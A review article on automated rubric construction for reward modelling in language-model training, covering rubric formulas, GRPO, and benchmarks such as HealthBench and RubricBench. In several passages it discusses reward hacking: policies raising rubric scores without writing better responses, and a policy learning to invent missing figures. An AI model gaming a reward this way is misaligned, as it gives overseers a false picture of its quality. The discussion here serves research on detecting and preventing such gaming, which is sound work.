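# Automated rubric construction for open-ended reward modelling

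## What a rubric is and how it becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a task. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently, and AI researchers adopted it to grade the output of large language models. In 2025, several groups also used these grades as rewards to train models. One model writes an answer, a second checks it against the rubric, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This training uses thousands of prompts, each with its own rubric, and paying experts to write that many is expensive. Researchers therefore have a language model write the rubrics, which is called automated rubric construction.

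### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a number, the reward, for every response from the model being trained, which is called the policy. Until recently, the reward for open-ended prompts usually came from a reward model, a separate neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one a person would prefer. This method works for almost any prompt, but it needs many comparisons. The network also learns patterns that have little to do with quality. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, list response length, formatting quirks and the biases of individual annotators. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that developers lose control over the standard for judging responses, because it exists only as an aggregate of many people's choices.

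For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the known one, or run the policy's code against a set of tests, and return a reward of 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a neural network, so developers can train for longer before training breaks down. Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to RLVR.

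No such program exists for advice, essays or most medical answers. Two good replies to a patient with chest pain may have almost no wording in common, and a fluent, factually correct reply may still omit a crucial warning. When Kimi announced its K2 model, it gave the research report as a typical task that nobody can verify automatically. A developer can ask a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10, but Wolfe notes that such judges favour long responses and their own writing, and struggle with questions they cannot answer themselves. A rubric replaces the vague request for an overall rating with several narrow questions.

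### Criteria, weights and the verifier

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are put into words, organised, split into independent units, and checkable unit by unit. It also distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric lists statements that are either true or false of a response. Rubric-based training relies heavily on atomic rubrics because yes-or-no answers are easy to add up.

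Developers used written criteria to train models before they used rubrics. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, applied a fixed list of principles to every prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different stages: developers fix the constitution before they see any prompt, while a rubric depends on the prompt.

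Suppose the rubric for a prompt $x$ has $K$ criteria. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$ that expresses its importance. The verifier, usually another language model, reads the response $y$ and returns $s_k = 1$ if the response meets the criterion and $s_k = 0$ if it does not. The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Gunjal and colleagues use this form and point out that RLVR is the special case with one criterion of weight 1. Shan and Shao write the sum without the denominator. In a training batch that mixes prompts, omitting it would tend to produce larger reward gaps between responses, and so larger updates, for a prompt with twenty criteria than for one with seven.

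Some criteria describe faults, and a fault carries a negative weight. The denominator then has to change too, since adding negative weights to it would let a flawless response score above 1. Summing only the positive weights avoids this:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

A response with every merit and no fault scores 1, and a bad enough response scores below 0 unless the designer sets negative scores to 0. The designer can instead reword the fault as a merit ("avoids misinformation") with a positive weight. Without a cut-off at 0, both versions rank responses identically. If the original merits' weights sum to $W$ and the fault's weight has magnitude $v$, rewording multiplies the score difference between any two responses by $W/(W+v)$, which makes it smaller.

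### A worked example

In one prompt from the medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released, a 65 kg man has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but prudent practice is to start with about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The generated rubric has seven criteria, and five are enough to show how the reward is calculated.

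Response A might recommend about 150 mEq and explain why a partial correction is safer, without giving a formula or discussing the blood values. Response B might work through the formula with the patient's weight and blood values, arrive at 780 mEq, and recommend the full amount without a warning.

| Criterion | Label | Generated weight | Training weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | no | yes |
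| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | Important | 4 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Gives the full amount with no mention of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | 0.9, reworded as a merit | no | yes |

The positive generated weights sum to 17. Response A scores (5 + 4) / 17 = 0.53 and Response B scores (5 + 3 − 1) / 17 = 0.41. Response A wins by only 0.12, even though Response B would give the patient five times the recommended dose.

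For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the generated numbers with a fixed weight for each label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfalls are worded positively, so a response scores by avoiding the error. A now scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4.3 = 0.60 and B scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 4.3 = 0.40. The verifier's findings haven't changed, but the gap has grown from 0.12 to 0.21, almost entirely because the pitfall now weighs nearly as much as an essential fact.

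### From scores to updates

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the algorithm most often used to train a policy on these scores. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and each receives a reward $R_i$. In the version described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, $A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response is given that advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. If A and B made up the whole group, their average reward under the training weights would be 0.50 and their advantages would be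 about +0.10 and −0.10.

If every response in the group gets the same score, whether 0.9 or 0.1, each reward equals the average and each advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the policy update except the penalty for drift. A rubric is therefore useless for training when every response meets all of its criteria, or when no response meets any of them, however sensible the criteria look. The same thing happens with verifiable tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) says that problems that are too easy or too hard yield little signal, and that Moonshot keeps only those of moderate difficulty.

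Differences between scores also have to reflect differences in quality. A verifier that grades one of two equally good responses more leniently gives it an undeserved advantage. *R3* (2025), which trains reward models to score responses against written rubrics, reports that GRPO on these scores generally did worse, and was less stable, than direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and needs no absolute score. The paper attributes this to poorly calibrated scores, which is plausible, but the comparison alone does not prove it.

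### HealthBench, the expert standard

The best-known collection of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues released in May 2025 to test language models for medical use. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues count about 48,000 criteria in total, or roughly ten per conversation. The criteria are objective and self-contained, and each adds or deducts points according to its weight. A language model checks them one at a time, and the benchmark reports an overall score and a score on each of five axes.

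Researchers use HealthBench to measure whether training on generated rubrics improves medical answers. Its physician-written criteria also give them a rare chance to compare machine-written rubrics with human ones.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, published *Rubrics as Rewards* in July 2025, and much of the later work builds on their method. They gave a strong language model a question and a reference answer and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense to a non-expert without outside information. The model gave each one a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight, and a label. Essential criteria covered facts or safety checks without which a response is invalid, Important criteria covered key reasoning and completeness, Optional criteria covered style and extra depth, and Pitfall criteria covered common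 mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt, just above the requested minimum of 7.

Such a pipeline can easily give a generated pitfall the wrong sign. For a chemistry question about boric acid, the model generated the criterion that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" a certain rule applies, and gave it a weight of −1. Read literally, the formula would deduct a point from every response that avoided the mistake.

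The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the verifier was GPT-4o-mini. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The team compared two ways of computing the reward. Explicit aggregation checks each criterion separately and applies the formula above. Implicit aggregation shows the whole rubric to a judge, which gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative improvement over training on a judge's rating without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The authors found fixed weighted sums more controllable but sometimes brittle. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being correct and concise, did worse than using prompt-specific rubrics.

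A second experiment bears more directly on automation. The team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

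Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did as well as the physicians' rubrics. When the model wrote them without reference answers, most of the advantage disappeared. The paper describes even this weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points and the paper gives no margin of error.

Their tests of rubric design gave less clear-cut results. Full rubrics scored 37.2%, and rubrics cut down to the Essential criteria scored 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged. The researchers suspect that good pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to anticipate how a model will fail. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, so the careful weighting that mattered so much in the bicarbonate example did not visibly help here.

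GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards during training and also graded the trained policies on HealthBench, so part of the gain there may reflect where that model grades leniently. A test with the same grader cannot rule out rubric gaming, in which a policy raises its rubric reward without writing better responses. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but safer evidence, since those questions have known answers.

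### Tests of ranking

Training runs are expensive, so researchers often test a rubric or judge before training on pairs of responses in which one is labelled better. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rubric or judge ranks that response higher.

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to build a test of how accurately judges pick the better of two answers. They took 3,027 clinician-approved answers, had the model o3 write a subtly worse version of each, and screened the results by hand. Giving judges a rubric raised their accuracy at every model size, and small models improved the most.

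RewardBench measures the same ability on pairs of responses from ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench measures whether a judge can pick the objectively correct response to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports an average of 87.0% for DeepSeek-V3 on RewardBench, rising to 89.6% with a majority vote over six judgements. Random choice would score 50%. High preference accuracy is encouraging, but these pairs are fixed, and a policy in training keeps producing new responses aimed at whatever the scoring method rewards.

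### Rubrics in laboratory training

Rubrics are also used to train large models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek-AI combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it used a reward model that writes out its evaluation, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

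In July 2025, Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* described a quite different method. K2 acts as its own critic, comparing its responses in pairs against a mixture of rubrics and ranking them, so no checklist total enters the reward. Three core rubrics apply broadly: clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone free of flattery. Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot continually retrains the critic on responses to prompts with verifiable answers to keep its judgments from drifting.

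Moonshot also added two prohibitions to stop the policy from getting higher scores from the critic without writing better responses. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response. The company concedes that K2 may sound more certain than the evidence allows, because its rules penalise hedges such as "this may not be accurate" and favour a single decisive recommendation.

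## Why writing the rubric became a research problem

Experts can write rubrics for a benchmark, but rarely for a whole training set. Chen and colleagues report that HealthBench needed 262 physicians. ResearchRubrics, which tests long research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce about 2,500 criteria, and ExpertLongBench, a test of professional tasks, took over ten hours of expert time per task. At ten hours each, rubrics for the 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would take a hundred people a year of full-time work. The expert collections also cover few fields, so a team that wants to train on travel advice or fiction has no existing rubrics to build on.

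A language model can easily write a rubric for any prompt, but the result is often shallow. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model working from the prompt alone lists general qualities such as clarity and coherence, and misses the facts and typical mistakes that determine whether an answer is good. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares such rubrics with expert ones on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, and finds little shared wording and only moderate similarity according to a language-model judge. This alone is weak evidence, because two good rubrics can differ in wording. Chen and colleagues also cite a test in which GPT-4o judged less accurately with prompt-only rubrics than with no rubric.

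Training makes these defects matter more. In one prompt from a benchmark described below, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. A careful person would want the response to ask for the rate, but a model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead. A judge using that rubric picks the wrong response once. A policy trained on it would get a below-average reward each time it asked for the rate and an above-average one each time it made up a figure, so it would gradually stop asking. The average reward would rise throughout, so the training curve would not reveal the problem.

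*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) tested how much the rubric matters in practice by training the same policy, Qwen3.5-9B, twice on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. The two runs used the same training recipe and verifier (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and differed only in the method that generated the rubrics. On 500 other prompts, graded with the physicians' criteria, one policy scored 3.2 points higher on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.3). It kept its lead when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 regraded the same responses. The gain is modest, but it came from the rubrics alone, and both sets of rubrics came from elaborate pipelines.

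Most earlier research studied how to turn a rubric into a reward and took the rubric itself as given. In June 2026, Mei and colleagues instead treated rubric design as "a first-class learning problem". On this view, rubric construction needs its own objectives, tests and methods. Tkachenko and colleagues propose three objectives: a rubric should separate better responses from worse ones, cover the requirements and mistakes that matter, and still expose faults in responses from stronger future models. A test of rubric construction had already appeared in March.

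### RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, set out to measure how much accuracy a judge loses when a model writes its rubric instead of a person. They needed pairs of responses with a known better one, and took them from three existing preference collections: HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Most pairs in such collections are easy, so the team kept only those that met at least one of three conditions:

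- The prompt makes several demands at once, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents has to avoid jargon, even if nobody says so.
- The worse response looks better. It is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted, or more confident in tone.
- The final answer is not enough to settle which response is better, and judge models' written evaluations contain at least two kinds of reasoning error, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

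This left 1,147 pairs. About 37% are general chat, 24% coding and 24% science and mathematics, and the rest test instruction following and safety.

Two annotators then independently wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. They did not see the responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to the winning response. For example, if a prompt asked for a walking tour for elderly people, they could infer from the prompt alone that the route needs rest breaks. A senior reviewer merged the two rubrics and kept only the criteria on which they agreed. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

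The table shows each judge's preference accuracy with no rubric, with a rubric the judge generated from the prompt, and with the human rubric. Judges are sorted by the accuracy gap between the human and self-generated rubrics, largest first.

| Judge | Human rubric | Self-generated rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
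| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |

Human rubrics beat self-generated ones by 22 to 28 points, typically about 27 according to the paper. The gap is nearly as wide for the strongest judges as for GPT-4o-mini. Self-generated rubrics help, but judges other than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini gain only 1.6 to 4.4 points from them.

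The gap between generated and human rubrics is largest on safety prompts. Pipelines that generated their own rubrics chose the better response in 25% to 39% of these pairs, while pipelines given human rubrics did so in 89% to 95%. One prompt asked for explicit content about a real celebrity. The model turned the request into a checklist of the details the user wanted, so the refusal failed and the response that complied passed.

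Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more computation would help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics repeatedly changed accuracy by a point or less. Adding human criteria helped much more. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, already higher than with a complete generated rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

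These results rule out two easy fixes, sampling more rubrics and asking for revisions, but not every use of extra computation. Tkachenko and colleagues tested draft criteria on responses from a strong and a weak model, then added and removed criteria in two rounds. They used the resulting rubrics and expert rubrics to score responses from eight other models, some of them newer. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.364 to 0.428. Their pipeline used information that a model rereading its own draft lacks, namely which criteria the weak model passed more often than the strong one.

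### The human control

A judge might do badly with a generated rubric because the rubric is poor or because the judge cannot apply it. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues asked two people experienced in evaluating language models to judge 100 randomly chosen pairs, using both the human rubrics and rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini judged the same pairs under the same conditions.

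| Evaluator | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

On these 100 pairs, the wording and choice of criteria mattered far more than who applied them. Replacing Gemini's rubric with a human one added 29 to 31 points, while having a person instead of Gemini apply the rubric added 7 to 9. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by several points in either direction (about ten for the 61.0%), but that is too little to explain the effect of the rubric.

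The study has no condition in which people judged without a rubric, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from good rubrics helping people and how much from bad ones misleading them. Because the task required people to follow the rubric, those who would have chosen correctly on their own may have chosen wrongly when given a faulty one.

### How much of the gap comes from the benchmark

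Zhang and colleagues chose many of the pairs because surface cues favour the worse response, and others because judge models had reasoned badly about them. This explains how DeepSeek-V3.2 could score 38.8% without a rubric, well below chance. The selection probably also widens the gap between human-written and generated rubrics, since the filter for unstated demands picks prompts where a person's sense of what the user wants helps most. The 27-point gap therefore applies to difficult pairs and is not an estimate of the average loss from using generated rubrics.

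The gap between human and generated rubrics looks smaller on ordinary prompts. In the HealthBench training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics were only 2.8 points better than generated ones, even when the generator saw no reference answer. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested self-generated rubrics on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.0% without a rubric to 50.6% with one, while the score of the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. RewardBench 2 has no human rubrics for comparison, so these results cannot measure the gap, but they show that generated rubrics can fail to help outside RubricBench.

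The human rubrics also reflect one team's view of the task, because the same project decided which prompts contain unstated demands and wrote the criteria for those demands. The accuracy figures are partly independent of that view, since the preference labels came from the source collections. Measures of how closely a generated rubric matches the human one depend more on that view, because they treat it as the truth.

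Another team might have written quite different rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases, working from the same reference solutions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by 3.6 criteria on average. On one case, the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Scores from an automatically generated rubric agreed with the human scores almost as closely as the human graders agreed with one another. RubricBench's reviewers merged each pair of drafts into one rubric, which makes the test cleaner but hides this kind of disagreement. Having a second team write rubrics for the same 1,147 pairs would give a fairer idea of human performance.

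By June 2026, one method had nearly closed the gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that, with the same open-weight judge throughout, its generated rubrics came within 0.3 points of the human ones on RubricBench, where the judge's own rubrics had trailed by 24.1. Human rubrics kept a lead mainly in safety. If this result holds elsewhere, the original gap reflected how models were prompted in early 2026, not a fixed limit on what they can write. That weakens the more pessimistic reading of RubricBench, but it also strengthens the case for research on rubric construction, since the improvement came from a better method of writing rubrics.

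Other methods have not matched Support Vector Rubrics. In October 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues compared six others, which scored between 52.4% and 59.8% on RubricBench. They counted only pairs in which the two rubric scores differed by more than 0.10, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They attribute the low scores to the benchmark's deliberately difficult pairs.

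Matching experts may also be the wrong goal for training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B policy on HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 of the hardest cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the verifier in both stages. The policy scored 27.75 when trained on the benchmark's own expert rubrics and 36.64 when a rubric generator trained alongside it and adapted to its progress. The generator was rewarded partly for staying close to the expert rubrics. Without that part of the reward, the policy still reached 34.00, but its score on a second medical test fell to 41.70, from 56.04 before training. Expert rubrics were more useful here for guiding the generator than as a direct reward for the policy.

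### Would better verifiers do as well?

If most errors arose when the verifier applied the criteria, researchers would do better to improve the verifier than the rubrics. Some evidence supports improving the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that policies trained with weak verifiers gained rubric reward that stronger models did not confirm, and that stronger verifiers greatly reduced the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, uses programs to check the criteria they can and a language model to check the rest. This helped reduce the number of criteria wrongly marked as met, and the trained models did better on average than those trained with RLVR alone.

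Chen and colleagues cite a study in which adding rubrics to a judge improved it only marginally and took more than eight times the computation. In the same study, judges that reasoned before answering were about 10 points more accurate than those that did not. A team with a fixed budget might reasonably switch to a reasoning judge before adding rubrics.

The human control shows that this approach cannot fix a poor rubric. People are about as good a verifier as anyone could hope for on these tasks, yet they reached only 61.0% with Gemini's rubrics. On the savings question, a perfect verifier would still mark the arithmetic as correct in the response with the invented interest rate.

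Training experiments support the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that even with strong verification, policies' responses became more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant, and judges who compared them without a rubric found that overall quality had fallen. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* notes that the quality of its generated rubrics can become the bottleneck once verification improves.

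Better verifiers are still worth having, since even the best judges in RubricBench got about 15% of pairs wrong with human rubrics. Shan and Shao suggest that verification itself has fundamental limits, because weak and strong verifiers make the same types of mistake in the same proportions. Equal proportions don't show this, because a verifier could make half as many mistakes of every type and the proportions would stay the same.

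### Would plain reward models or direct comparison do as well?

A more radical alternative is to drop the rubric for each prompt and judge responses as wholes. On RubricBench, the three ordinary reward models that return only a score got between 47.1% and 50.3%, no better than guessing. FARE, a trained judge built on a 20-billion-parameter open model, reached 54.5% without a rubric, beating GPT-4o-mini with either of the two rubric-writing methods Zhang and colleagues tried on it. The best pipeline with self-generated rubrics scored 58.1% in the same comparison, less than 4 points above FARE. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports a lead of more than 21 points for its own method over a leading reward model and the best direct judge.

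The strongest evidence for whole-response judgement comes from law. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys assessed model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, prepared at three levels of quality. Their judgements had an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 when they compared answers in pairs, and 0.150 when they scored answers against rubrics. Using comparisons in training would not obviously take more compute than using rubrics. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, and checking each response against a typical rubric of 7.5 criteria takes 120 checks, though each comparison requires reading two responses.

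*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) gives good reasons for caution about JudgmentBench. The benchmark's quality levels came from prompting a model to write better or worse answers, which shifted every aspect of quality at once and made the overall difference easy to see. Real answers tend to be strong on some issues and weak on others, which is the situation rubrics are meant for. Nobody had checked the benchmark's rubrics against graded answers, either. The review adds that the order and length of answers sway model judges comparing pairs, and that on US law exams a judge that compared answers using a rubric did as well as one that scored them separately. JudgmentBench is therefore a serious warning about untested rubrics, but the conditions of its comparison favour direct judgement.

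Yue and colleagues offer a middle course with Eval-Skill, which uses 100 labelled examples from a field such as mathematics or safety to write one reusable guide for judging responses in that field. The guide contains a procedure to follow and principles for particular situations. On RewardBench 2, the guides raised Qwen3-8B from 57.0% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3% to 86.8%, far above what either model achieved with rubrics it generated itself for each prompt. Part of the advantage may come from the labelled examples, which were drawn from the same benchmark and were not available for the self-generated rubrics. A guide also removes the need to write a new rubric for every prompt. But Yue and colleagues found that quality mattered here too. A poorly chosen procedure could make the judge worse, and repeated revision did not reliably improve it. They got their best results by generating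 several procedures and testing each on the labelled examples.

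## What a rubric generator is given to work from

The simplest rubric generator receives only the prompt. Others also receive sample responses, preference labels, search results or expert rubrics for similar prompts, and Gunjal and colleagues gave their generator a reference answer. One prompt from HealthBench shows how the input changes the criteria. A woman writes that she is in labour at a small rural health post with no advanced equipment or surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications.

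*RubricRAG* reproduces the physicians' rubric for this prompt, which has 14 criteria. Some are fairly general. A response earns 10 points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and 9 for naming warning signs such as heavy bleeding. Others need obstetric knowledge. A response earns 7 points for telling her to raise her hips and avoid pushing the umbilical cord back in if it comes out before the baby. It loses 10 points for telling her to perform the McRoberts manoeuvre, in which helpers press the mother's thighs towards her abdomen to free the baby's shoulders, because she cannot do this to herself. The rubric is also inconsistent, since one criterion rewards suggesting light pressure during prolonged labour and another deducts 10 points for much the same advice.

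### The prompt alone

Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote ten criteria from the same prompt alone. They include immediate transfer to a hospital that can operate (5 points), a list of danger signs (4) and clear steps for arranging transport (3). These are sensible, but none of the ten covers what she should do about the cord or bleeding while she waits.

The weights have a worse problem, the same sign error as in the boric acid rubric. Five of the ten criteria describe safeguards, such as not downplaying the urgency, but have negative points. The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so a response that meets all ten criteria scores (17 − 17) / 17 = 0. A response that gives the transfer advice and breaks every safeguard scores 1. The instructions may have caused this, since they ask for negative points on things a response "must avoid", and a model can easily write the criterion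 as "avoids" and still give it negative points.

The error seems to be common. When a small verifier (Qwen3-4B) scored physician-written responses to 300 HealthBench prompts, the average was 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics and −0.035 with the prompt-only ones. When Qwen3-14B was first given 20 expert rubrics for randomly chosen prompts, the second average rose to 0.397. Those examples contained little information about the prompt at hand, so they probably helped mainly by showing the correct format. But the rank correlation with the physicians' scores rose only from 0.43 to 0.47. A developer can easily fix the signs, but most of the disagreement about which responses are better will remain.

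### One sample response

Response grounding means showing a rubric generator responses as well as the prompt, so that it doesn't have to imagine every mistake a response might contain. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five open models, from Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Each model wrote rubrics from the prompt alone and then from the prompt plus one of its own responses, and also served as the verifier for its rubrics. Adding the response improved accuracy for every model on all three benchmarks (RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and PPE), by between 2.8 and 13.4 points. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, went from 52.3% to 64.4% on RewardBench 2.

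The benefit was smaller in training. Fu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B policy on 2,000 prompts from real chats, with GPT-4o as the rubric generator and GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Adding the sample response raised the policy's score from 60.0 to 62.0 on BiGGen Bench, a test of nine general skills, and from 26.0 to 28.7 on the hard subset of HealthBench.

In the labour example, suppose the sample response recommends the McRoberts manoeuvre. A generator with knowledge of the manoeuvre can write a criterion against it. This improves the rubric's discriminability, which is how well its scores separate responses of different quality. It does little for coverage, the share of important points that the rubric checks. If the sample never mentions the cord, it doesn't prompt the generator to write a criterion about the cord.

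The main trade-off in response grounding is that the criteria become more specific but depend on which faults and virtues appear in the sample. This dependence matters more in training than in a fixed test. Once the policy stops recommending the manoeuvre, every response passes that criterion, so it no longer affects the advantages. If the policy then develops a new fault, the rubric may not cover it. A generator can also mistake an incidental feature of the sample for a requirement.

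The same effect may influence human experts. The physicians' rubric deducts 10 points for recommending steam from boiled eucalyptus or neem to treat fever. They probably added this criterion after reading a response that suggested the remedy.

Showing the generator more responses does not reliably help. Fu and colleagues also tested Chasing the Tail, a method that refines a rubric by comparing several strong and varied responses. It did worse than a single sample in 9 of the 15 comparisons.

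### A better and a worse response

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, give the generator two or more responses and tell it which is better. Their method, Contrastive Rubric Generation, has three steps, all in one instruction to GPT-4.1-Mini:

1. Extract every explicit requirement in the prompt, such as a length limit, as a "hard rule".
2. List the concrete reasons why the preferred response is better.
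3. Turn each reason into a "principle" that would apply to any topic. A criterion that mentions particular facts, names or events is invalid.

One of their examples asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric makes the limit a hard rule and includes "use original expressions" as one of its principles. With this rubric, their judge rejected a response that ran over the limit, while two other judge models preferred it for its detail.

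The labour prompt has almost no explicit requirements, so its rubric would consist mostly of principles. Suppose the preferred response urges transfer and the rejected one recommends the McRoberts manoeuvre. In the second step, the generator might note that the woman cannot perform the manoeuvre on herself. In the third, it might turn this into "the response recommends only actions that the reader can carry out".

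The third step makes the principle less specific to these two responses, since it now covers other impossible advice too. It also removes the medical knowledge. The physicians' criterion states what the manoeuvre involves, but a verifier applying the principle has to supply that information itself. The instruction about the umbilical cord could not appear in the rubric even if the preferred response got it right. Contrastive generation is better suited to prompts where quality depends on following instructions and communicating well than to prompts where it depends on particular facts.

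A preference label also says which response is better without saying why. If the preferred response is longer, better sourced and more polite, the generator has to guess which difference mattered. Liu and colleagues therefore filter the rubrics. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads the rubric and compares the same responses, and its choices have to agree with the labels. If $P$ is the set of pairs that can be formed from the responses to a prompt, the rubric survives when

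$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{the judge prefers } a \text{ to } b\right]\ \ge\ 0.5,$$

where $a$ is always the response labelled better. With two responses there is only one pair, and the judge has to get it right. Four responses form six pairs, so three correct choices are enough, although Liu and colleagues then keep the rubric only for the pairs that the judge got right.

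The filter removes rubrics that mislead the judge, but it is a weak test of whether the others help. The generator was given the labels when it wrote the criteria, and the filter tests them on the same responses. If the judge would have chosen correctly without a rubric, even an empty rubric will pass. The filter also cannot correct a bad label. For the science and medical prompts, two reward models picked the best and worst responses, so any bias they have toward length or formatting can carry over into the rubrics.

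Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator and a judge on the surviving rubrics, and their main results come from this pair, called Rubric-RM. In use, the generator is given only the prompt. With Qwen3-8B as the base for both parts, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% over ten preference tests. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, writing and applying its own rubrics, averaged 57.7%, and the best of the other 7B judges reached 61.7%. The fine-tuning changed the judge as well as the generator, so the 12.4-point gain does not show how much the contrast contributed. A fairer test would fine-tune the same two models on rubrics written without the responses.

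### A rubric distilled from 70 preferences

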